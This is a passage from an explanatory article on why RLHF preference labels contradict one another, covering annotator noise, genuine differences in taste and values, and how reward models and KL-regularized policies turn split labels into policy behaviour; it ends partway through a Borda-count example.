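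The researchers then sorted the pairs by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On held-out pairs, models trained on the lowest 20 percent did worse than chance, and those trained on the next 20 percent did about as well as chance. In many pairs with gaps near zero, the two responses were similar in quality. In one, a user wants help planning an outdoor running routine, and both responses just ask what kind she has in mind. Reversing the labels in the lowest group made those pairs useful for training, which is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong by the standard of the rest of the data.

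It is less clear whether the suspect labels were wrong by any other standard. Ten models trained on the same labels will all learn the majority's pattern, so they will vote against a minority's labels whether that minority was careful or careless. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4 percent of the 500 most suspect labels in the validation set, but its judgments may reflect the same preferences as the majority's. The dataset also mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues suspected that the two aims might conflict, after their corrections improved responses to harmful prompts more than responses to ordinary ones.

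Suspect labels also appear in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4 rather than human raters. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the original labels in a sample from UltraFeedback.

### How much flipping training tolerates

Researchers can test how much label noise a model tolerates by deliberately reversing some labels. Im and Li proved that when the preferred and rejected cases are far apart in the model's internal representation, and there are enough examples, errors stay near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50 percent. The amount of data needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so a 30 percent flip rate requires about six times as many labels as clean data, and a 40 percent rate requires 25 times as many. When they trained Llama models on statements expressing various attitudes, accuracy stayed high over a wide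 range of flip rates for an attitude the model represented distinctly, but fell at much lower rates for one it did not.

Tests of what models write are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons by direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from the pairs. They used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels, where a score of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. The score was 45.9 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped, 41.7 with 20 percent, and 34.5 with 30 percent. The corrected loss, supplied with the true flip rate, raised the last figure only to 40.0. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 10 percent more flipping can cut a model's win rate by 30 percent. Im and Li had measured only whether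 a model ranked the correct one of two fixed answers higher, which is probably an easier test.

Two newer methods, which adjust individual labels according to how far they differ from the model's predictions, stayed above 50 percent at every flip rate. This supports the noise view less than it appears to, because the methods were poor at finding the flipped labels. The one designed by Luo and colleagues flagged about 30 percent of the flipped labels and 11 to 13 percent of the others. Both methods also beat ordinary training when no labels were flipped, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors or because relying less on surprising labels helps in general.

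All of these language-model tests flipped labels at random. A learner can allow for frequent random errors much more easily than for errors that are all wrong in the same way. Xu and colleagues argue that real mistakes depend on what the rater is reading, since long or difficult responses are easier to get wrong. Luo and colleagues simulated something similar by tying the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Ordinary training learned a preference direction about 22 degrees from the true one under random flips and 34 degrees from it under flips tied to the feature. Their own method reduced the 34 degrees only to 32.

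### What averaging requires

Averaging works under three conditions. The raters must judge by the same criterion, because otherwise there is no single right answer for the majority to find. Each rater must have an attitude stable enough to measure. The raters' errors must be independent and must not be biased in one direction.

The vote example depends heavily on the last condition. Suppose each rater is still right 70 percent of the time, but on one pair in five a confusing guideline makes all of them wrong together. On the other pairs each is right 87.5 percent of the time. A panel of five is then right on about 79 percent of all pairs, and no panel of any size can exceed 80 percent. Raters might also be right only 40 percent of the time on some kind of pair, for example because they skim long answers and miss the error in the more confident one. A majority of five is then right on only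 32 percent of those pairs, and larger panels do worse.

AI raters can look very reliable and still fail this condition. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions on behalf of 340 respondents, ten times each. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98. These were simulated survey answers, but the same problem applies to preference labels. If a nearly deterministic rater makes a mistake, it will usually repeat it when asked again, so averaging ten of its answers won't remove the mistake.

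### The same annotator on similar prompts

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters' attitudes are stable enough for averaging to work. They accept that it works when raters share a criterion, hold settled views and have a fair way to express them, and they think many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response meet these conditions. They doubt that contested questions of value do, and those are the questions on which alignment researchers most want human judgment.

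The researchers used the datasets PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. A pair counted as a conflict if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of a person's score shifts. The median annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4 percent of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in a related measure of inconsistency, so a developer could not fix the problem by screening out raters with particular traits.

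Those rates almost certainly overstate how often people contradict themselves, because similar prompts are not identical and some of the reversals may be reasoned distinctions. The PRISM matching also compared prompts, but people were scoring responses, and someone who gives a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 50 is not contradicting herself. Of 136 conflicts that the researchers examined further, only 65 involved the same response.

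The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in substance, according to the researchers. One prompt asks how a named middle school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its eighth graders. Annotators rated the second 23 points more harmful on average. That distinction seems sensible, but the 15-point rule would count it as a conflict. The three pairs that differ only in wording are a fairer test. In those pairs, 29 percent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

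One of those three pairs is especially hard to explain as noise. Both prompts ask for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the first version 100 and the second 0, which could be a slip. But annotators also rated the first about 15 points higher on average. If the requests really are equivalent, the wording shifted ratings in one direction, and averaging across 91 people did not remove that shift.

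### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

To find out what caused the conflicts, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same prompt and response from the same model at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four types.

The researchers classed 25 cases as *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but give one because somebody asked. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same survey question months apart were close to random. One PRISM annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54,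 perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Four were *measurement artifacts*, where the rating process failed. In one, a chatbot repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored it 1 once and 47 the other time, presumably without reading it. The researchers classed only one as a *genuine preference* that had not yet settled.

The sorting required a lot of judgment, and the researchers say others might classify borderline cases differently. They also looked only at conflicts, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

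The noise view fits some of the four types better than others. Non-attitudes are close to harmless if they are truly random, because they split 50/50 and the reward model learns a gap of zero between two responses that nobody cares about. (It learns the same gap when half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, so its scores don't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.) Constructed preferences can average out too, if different considerations occur to different people. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But if everyone sees the same wording or layout and it brings the same consideration to mind, the model learns the effect of that wording or layout. Measurement artifacts call for a better rating form, because collecting more labels with the old form won't remove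 them.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the least consistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. If inconsistency were neutral noise, removing those annotators should have left the average verdict about where it was. The researchers also describe filtering as shifting mean ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

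The flips are also hard to attribute to inconsistency alone. In simulations, five-person panels drawn from the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the majority verdict of panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. With only five people voting, a close verdict can change when the membership does.

The larger problem is how they measured consistency for this test. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and checked whether a person's ratings varied less within a theme than across a random selection of her ratings. An annotator who thinks every privacy question is dangerous therefore looks more consistent than one who rates a question about school record-keeping at 5 and a request for a stranger's home address at 95, although the second may be more careful. The result shows that the choice of annotators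 affects the verdict. It is much weaker evidence that unreliable people are biased toward leniency, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Retesting people on identical pairs

The cleanest check is to show people the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge again pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called one response much better, they repeated the choice 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

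The sample is tiny, but close calls reversed more often than clear ones, which is roughly what the noise view predicts. If each person had a fixed preference and independently reported it correctly 80 percent of the time, the two answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. Averaging the answers of raters that accurate is well worth doing. But a 68 percent match would also fit people whose preferences had changed in three days, or who were guessing on some pairs and certain on others.

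However, retesting can't show whether raters share a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers on every retest and still contradict the other on half the dataset.

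## The view that disagreement records real differences in values and taste

Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists six things to consider, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator who likes thorough advice picks the long response, and one who prefers a quick answer picks the short one. Both annotators read carefully and would probably make the same choice next week, so retesting them would reveal no error in either label.

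If many opposite labels are like these, they are accurate reports of what different people prefer. The mistake comes later, when a developer trains on them as though one person had given both. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how many people like long answers.

The necklace question comes from one of two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined in *Diverging Preferences* (2025). The paper has some of the best evidence for this view. Simple agreement rates are easier to find, but they are less conclusive than one might expect.

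### How often annotators agree

The labelers who produced training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) has a lower figure, about 63 percent, but it measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, not among crowdworkers. It also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample.

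*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an older OpenAI project, gives more detailed agreement rates. Labelers comparing two summaries agreed 72 percent of the time. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, 80 percent of the easiest, and about 95 percent of those they had discussed. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

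The rise to 77 percent is about what the noise view predicts. If every pair had one better summary and each person picked it 83 percent of the time, two people would agree on 72 percent of pairs, and the majority vote of three people would match a researcher's choice on 78 percent. But the same numbers would result if 17 percent of people, not always the same ones, sincerely preferred the less popular summary in each pair. Distinguishing mistakes from differences in taste requires knowing what people disagree about.

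Zhang and colleagues investigated this using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing either response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference.

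By that definition, preferences diverged on about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These results differ less from those of the early papers than they seem to, because a single dissenter can make a pair diverge. If each of four annotators picks the more popular response 88 percent of the time, any two of them will agree on 79 percent of pairs, but all four will agree on only 60 percent. Under a stricter definition, which requires a significant preference on each side, 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

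### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten types. Four concern refusals, which matter most for safety training. The table lists the other six, with the share of diverging pairs in which each was a cause.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes itself as a database server, the other starts acting like one | 20% | 22% |
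| Length | The gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional styles of hot pot, compared feature by feature or city by city | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat, explained at two levels of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | An algebra question answered with a method for finding prime numbers | 14% | 24% |

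The shares add up to more than 100 percent because disagreement over a single pair can have several causes. Over 75 percent of the disagreements involved factors such as length, technical level or an underspecified request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

That conclusion is plausible, but the low share for errors supports it less than it seems to. "Errors" here means faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others. The taxonomy has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button. The researchers also assigned causes after the fact. If an annotator had chosen between the two necklace answers at random, anyone looking for a reason would still have noticed the difference in length. The coding also took judgment, and when three of the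 researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, counting only identical lists of causes as agreement.

Different tastes don't quite explain disagreement over underspecified requests either. Whoever typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" presumably wanted one of the two things, and the annotators were guessing which. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to infer what the user intended, and acknowledged that they could get it wrong because they hadn't written the prompts. When two labelers guess differently about the same user, one of them may well be mistaken, although neither was careless. About a fifth of the diverging pairs therefore involve missing information, and a response that asks the user what she meant might satisfy everyone.

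### High agreement after filtering

Many published datasets show far less disagreement, partly because their developers removed it before publishing them. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual annotations to study those pairs.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA produced the public version. Weighted kappa for helpfulness scores was 0.465 at first. The team clarified its guidelines, its labeling contractor removed annotators it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others, and only the three closest scores out of as many as five stayed in the data. Kappa rose to 0.706. The team then dropped the samples on which scores still differed by more than two points, about 10 percent of the total, and kappa reached 0.791. By the end, about half of all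 the annotations were gone. (These kappas measure agreement on scores for single responses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.389 for preferences.)

Keeping only the closest three of five ratings raises measured agreement even when the ratings are random. If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three will always match, and a developer who keeps only those three can report perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's scales because they have more than two points, but it still inflates kappa.

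Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a later dataset of 40,476 pairs. They too kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. They explain that such a gap suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. The filter removes pairs of both kinds, although only an oversight is a defect in the label.

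### Differences between people and countries

If disagreement records values, it should follow differences between people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and score the responses. Beforehand, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much various qualities of a model mattered to them. Qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with their own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Participants mostly agreed that a model should get its facts right, but disagreed about whether it matters that a model shares their values.

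The models' rankings also depended on who was judging. Compared with its overall rank, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, LLaMA-7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, since rankings based on random groups of 100 people varied a good deal. People in different places also asked about different things, so Kirk and colleagues looked at people who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed between people in these comparisons.

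The choice of raters can help one group at another's expense. In simulations with the American sample, letting 100 white participants choose the model appeared to serve the whole population better than letting a representative group of 100 choose, but it left nonwhite participants worse off.

Even so, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people in the PRISM dataset gave the same response very different scores, so some of the apparent variation between people must come from inconsistency within individuals. A much larger survey has a similar weakness. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values.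 Preferences varied widely within every country. But each person's score averages only a few choices, so some spread would appear even if everyone had picked at random.

The same researchers found that 21 language models, answering in English, covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to one prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. This may help explain why length and format are so prominent among the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one, but annotators can't reveal that difference if both responses are secular. A preference dataset can contain few conflicts over values because its pairs gave people little chance to express them.

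### What a single winner leaves out

Most preference data come from forced choices, which hide whether an annotator thought the losing response was bad or merely second best. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead let participants mark any number of responses acceptable, with a short reason for each verdict. The study used 107 prompts about local life and politics in Malaysia, each with three responses. Three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged each prompt's responses.

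On 79 percent of the prompts, a majority approved at least two responses. If a developer kept only the most popular response as the training target, the others would be lost. The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both dates are defensible, and keeping only 1957 would discard the other. On one of the study's prompts, about the use of Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a response that gave pragmatic corporate advice. Two of them also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business norms, which would be discarded if only the most popular response were kept.

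The 79 percent figure cannot show by itself that the extra responses were valid. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The written reasons are better evidence, because they suggest people had coherent grounds for accepting answers that did not come first. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which scores every response and so might preserve some of the support for the runner-up.

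Their more useful finding for contradictory labels is that participants accepted more than one response in 70 percent of the 321 individual judgments. Two people who both accept the same two responses may still give opposite labels when they have to pick a winner. A reward model would then receive a direct contradiction from people who don't disagree about what is acceptable.

### Agreement among AI raters

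AI raters disagree at rates much like those of OpenAI's early labelers. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models judge 50,013 response pairs, and two models picked the same winner 74.0 percent of the time on average. The models also compared the responses on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed 85.9 percent of the time about which response had more of an attribute. (That average leaves out two models that strongly favored a response because of its position; with them it is 83.6 percent.)

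In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated plan A more insightful, so the models agreed on these differences but weighted them differently. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute counted toward a model's choices and found that the weights differed between models but were stable for any one model. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. A small test with seven people had a similar result, with agreement on 23 selected cases of 62.1 percent about the winner and 92.3 percent about attributes.

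The high agreement on attributes partly reflects how the researchers counted comparisons. They included an attribute comparison only if a model gave the same answer with the responses in either order, which removes many close calls. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When models chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time. Accuracy isn't a matter of taste, so in many of the cases where they disagreed about it, one of the models must have been wrong.

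On other tasks, AI raters agree more than people do, which is not always an advantage. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared nine language models with human raters on ten questions about online comments, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance for any number of raters. The models agreed more than the people did on nine of the ten questions. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among the people. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, warns that more AI judges do not necessarily add independent measurements. A majority vote of eight such judges matched human verdicts less well than one small model trained on human preferences. A developer who switches to AI raters may therefore remove many contradictory labels while the people who use the model still disagree.

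### Does this view excuse careless labeling?

A developer could use this view as an excuse to stop checking whether annotators had read the responses. When someone points out that its labels conflict, it could reply that people have different values and tastes.

But if some disagreements are real, a developer has more reason to find out which ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) (the German word means "an end in itself") separates annotation errors from human label variation. An error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. Variation comes from real ambiguity and differences between people, and should not be eliminated through better training. The article attributes fewer than 25 percent of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* to pure annotation error. That claim is stronger than the taxonomy in *Diverging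 Preferences* supports, because the taxonomy's error category covers faulty responses, not careless annotators.

Some disagreement is certainly avoidable. Clearer guidelines probably account for part of the rise in HelpSteer2's kappa from 0.465 to 0.706, but nobody can tell how much, because dissenting scores were removed from the data at the same time. A fairer check is whether each annotator repeats her choice when she sees the same pair again, and whether the reason she gave at the time fits the responses. NVIDIA already asks annotators for a sentence or two of justification. The PRISM participant whose scores for one reply to "Hello" varied wildly would fail this check, and the two people with different views on necklaces would pass, whereas discarding whoever disagrees with the group doesn't distinguish between these cases.

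An annotator who is consistent and has a sensible reason may still have answered a different question from everyone else, because people interpret "helpful" differently. When this happens, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question before tailoring models to different users. An annotator who sincerely prefers the wrong algebra answer every time has still made a factual mistake.

### When a difference becomes a contradiction

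Two people who want different things do not contradict each other. But standard preference training ignores who gave each label, so "Maya prefers the long answer" and "Tom prefers the short answer" become "the long answer is better" and "the short answer is better." Those two labels do contradict each other, and a single model has to learn from both.

Traffic law works in a similar way. Britain requires people to drive on the left and France requires them to drive on the right, but the two rules don't conflict because each applies only in its own country. If someone merged the two codes and removed the names of the countries, drivers would have no lawful side of the road. Both rules were sound before the merger, but the merged code gives drivers no way to tell which one applies.

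So Fuller's principle is not a criticism of the annotators here, but it does apply to a developer who makes one model answer to all of them without a rule for choosing among their preferences. The rule can be simple. "Be brief unless the user asks for detail" would settle the necklace case, and a model asked about Malaysian independence can explain both dates. Even "do what most annotators preferred" is a rule, although it ignores the minority's preferences. The choice is hard when no single response serves both groups and nothing in the conversation shows which kind of person is asking. The developer then has to decide whom to disappoint. If it doesn't, training will still determine the outcome, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models often favored one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

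## Does a model average conflicting labels or pick a side?

When a developer leaves a conflict between labels unresolved, training still resolves it, and for a single pair a little algebra shows how. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters pick the frank answer to the painkiller question, A, and 40 pick the referral to a pharmacist, B. The reward model learns roughly the average of their verdicts, but the policy trained against it often does not. Depending on one setting, the policy may give the frank answer 60 percent of the time or nearly always. If the raters had split evenly, the policy would favor each answer as much as it did before preference training.

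### From labels to a score gap

Let p be the share of labels that favor A, and let g be the score gap, r_A − r_B. Averaged over all the labels on this pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is

average loss = −p · ln sigmoid(g) − (1 − p) · ln sigmoid(−g)

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(g) − p. As long as the reward model predicts less than a 60 percent chance of A, widening the gap lowers the loss. Once the prediction passes 60 percent, widening the gap raises it. The loss is lowest where sigmoid(g) equals p, so the best-fitting gap is

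g = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.41, a 51/49 split gives 0.04, and an even split gives zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) reach the same formula in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

### From a score gap to a policy

The policy's training maximizes its average score minus β times its divergence from the reference model. To keep things simple, suppose the policy can answer only A or B. Let q be its probability of answering A, and q_ref the reference model's. Training then maximizes

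q · r_A + (1 − q) · r_B − β · [q · ln(q / q_ref) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q_ref))]

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero and rearranging gives

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q_ref / (1 − q_ref)) + g / β

With any number of possible responses, the same reasoning gives

optimal policy(y) ∝ reference(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to." *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the full proof, which adds only the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

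Substituting the best-fitting gap into the two-answer formula shows what happens to the labels:

policy's odds of A = reference model's odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Optimization raises the label odds to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If 60 percent of the labels favor the frank answer, the label odds are 1.5 to 1. If the reference model is evenly split and β is 1, the policy's odds are also 1.5 to 1, so the policy gives the frank answer 60 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the frank answer about 98 percent of the time. So the reward model averages the labels, but optimizing against it with a small β makes the policy give the majority's answer almost every time.

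Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the point with a 51/49 split. With no penalty at all, the best policy always gives the answer that 51 percent prefer. A weak penalty comes close to this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mention 0.001 as an example of a low β, and at that value a 51/49 split produces odds of about e^40 to 1. (The effect of β depends on how widely the scores are spread, and developers often stop training before the policy reaches its optimum, so real policies can be less extreme.)

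The penalty limits this effect rather than causing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training on noisy rewards, finds that without a penalty all the probability ends up on one side. Any positive penalty leaves some probability on each side, although the smaller share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

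### Would matching the labels be better?

Xiao and colleagues regard the distortion as a bias and propose a training objective that removes it. The objective replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the policy's shares equal the reward model's. A direct version made one small model write gibberish. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under standard training. A second version, which matches the shares only among responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, kept the text readable and cut the mismatch with the reward model by 29 to 41 percent across models.

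Whether a developer should want a match depends on what the policy is for. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain asking a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80, so a model that reports only the more popular dish is not much help.

The painkiller question is different because each user gets one answer. If 60 percent of users want frank advice and the policy answers frankly 60 percent of the time at random, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of users get the kind of answer they want. Always being frank would satisfy 60 percent. Matching the labels is less fair to the minority than it looks, because the policy gives the minority's preferred answer without regard to who wants it. Doing better than 60 percent would require some sign of which answer each user wants.

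### When the labels tie, the reference model decides

When the labels split 50/50, their odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. So if the reference model gave the frank answer 80 percent of the time, the optimal policy does too, at every value of β. The next table shows how the reference model's probabilities and the labels combine.

| Labels favoring A | Even reference, β = 1 | Even reference, β = 0.1 | Reference 80% A, β = 1 | Reference 80% A, β = 0.1 |
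|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 86% | over 99% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 81% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 49% | 49% | 40% | 79% | 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 73% | 6% |

Preferences learned in earlier training decide ties, and they can also override a majority of labels. If the reference model favors A 80/20 and 60 percent of labels favor B, the policy still prefers A unless β is below about 0.29. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that weakening the penalty by lowering β has no effect on a tie. It will not make a rarer answer more likely if both answers score the same.

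Similarly, when the U.S. Supreme Court splits evenly, the lower court's judgment stands. But the lower court heard the case, whereas the reference model's tendency on painkillers may come from whatever medical text happened to be common in its training data. Fuller worried that people cannot follow contradictory rules, but a model trained on perfectly balanced contradictory labels still answers the question as it would have without any labels.

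Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reference model's influence may be very large. When they sampled two responses to a prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each additional word lowers a text's probability. However, users don't care about the exact wording. The reference model's tendency to be frank is the total probability of all the frank answers it might write, and that total may be close to one half even if any two individual answers differ greatly in probability.

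Exact ties may also be rarer than the label counts suggest, because raters tend to like familiar-sounding text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which responses annotators rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs they had rated equally correct. Annotators favored the more typical response, as measured by its probability under an untuned language model. If scores include a bonus of α times the log-probability under the reference model, the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With invented values of 0.1 for both α and β, that power is 2, and an 80/20 split between two equally good responses becomes 94/6. The study's estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula because they are based on average log-probability per token. Typical text may also be clearer, in which case the annotators had a good reason to prefer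 it.

### One label per pair and direct preference optimization

All of this assumes that the reward model is trained on the true split. When a developer collects only one label per pair, the observed share is always 100 or 0 percent, and the formula gives an infinite best-fitting gap.

Direct preference optimization is especially exposed to this problem, because it has no separate reward model. Its loss for a label favoring A is

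loss = −ln sigmoid(β · [ln(policy(A) / policy(B)) − ln(reference(A) / reference(B))])

The expression inside the sigmoid replaces the score gap. With only that one label, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves probability from B to A, and it reaches its minimum only when B has none. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this holds for any β, so the penalty stops working when there is the least data. A few more labels may not help, because if 80 percent of raters would choose A, three raters will be unanimous about half the time.

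Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think training a separate reward model softens the problem by accident. In practice, reward models don't fit unanimous labels perfectly, so their scores stay finite and the penalty can still restrain the policy. The paper proposes replacing direct preference optimization with IPO, which aims for a limited shift in the policy's log-odds. If training compares only A and B and draws each equally often, the shift is (p − 0.5)/β. With unanimous labels for A and β at 1, an evenly split policy moves to only 62 percent A. With labels split 60/40 in favor of A and β at 0.1, IPO gives A 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent under the standard objective.

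The infinite gap is a limit that real training may not approach. Changing a language model's answer to one prompt also affects its answers to similar ones, so opposite labels on two painkiller questions partly cancel even if neither question appears twice. The risk of a very large gap is greatest when a developer makes many passes over a small dataset and the model has enough capacity to memorize each label.

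### Three responses and the Borda count

With two responses, the reward model at least gives the higher score to the one most raters prefer, but with three it may not give the highest score to most raters' first choice. Suppose raters compare a full answer to the painkiller question, a cautious answer and a refusal. Sixty percent rank them in that order, and the other 40 percent rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

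| | Beats full | Beats cautious | Beats refusal | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cautious answer | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

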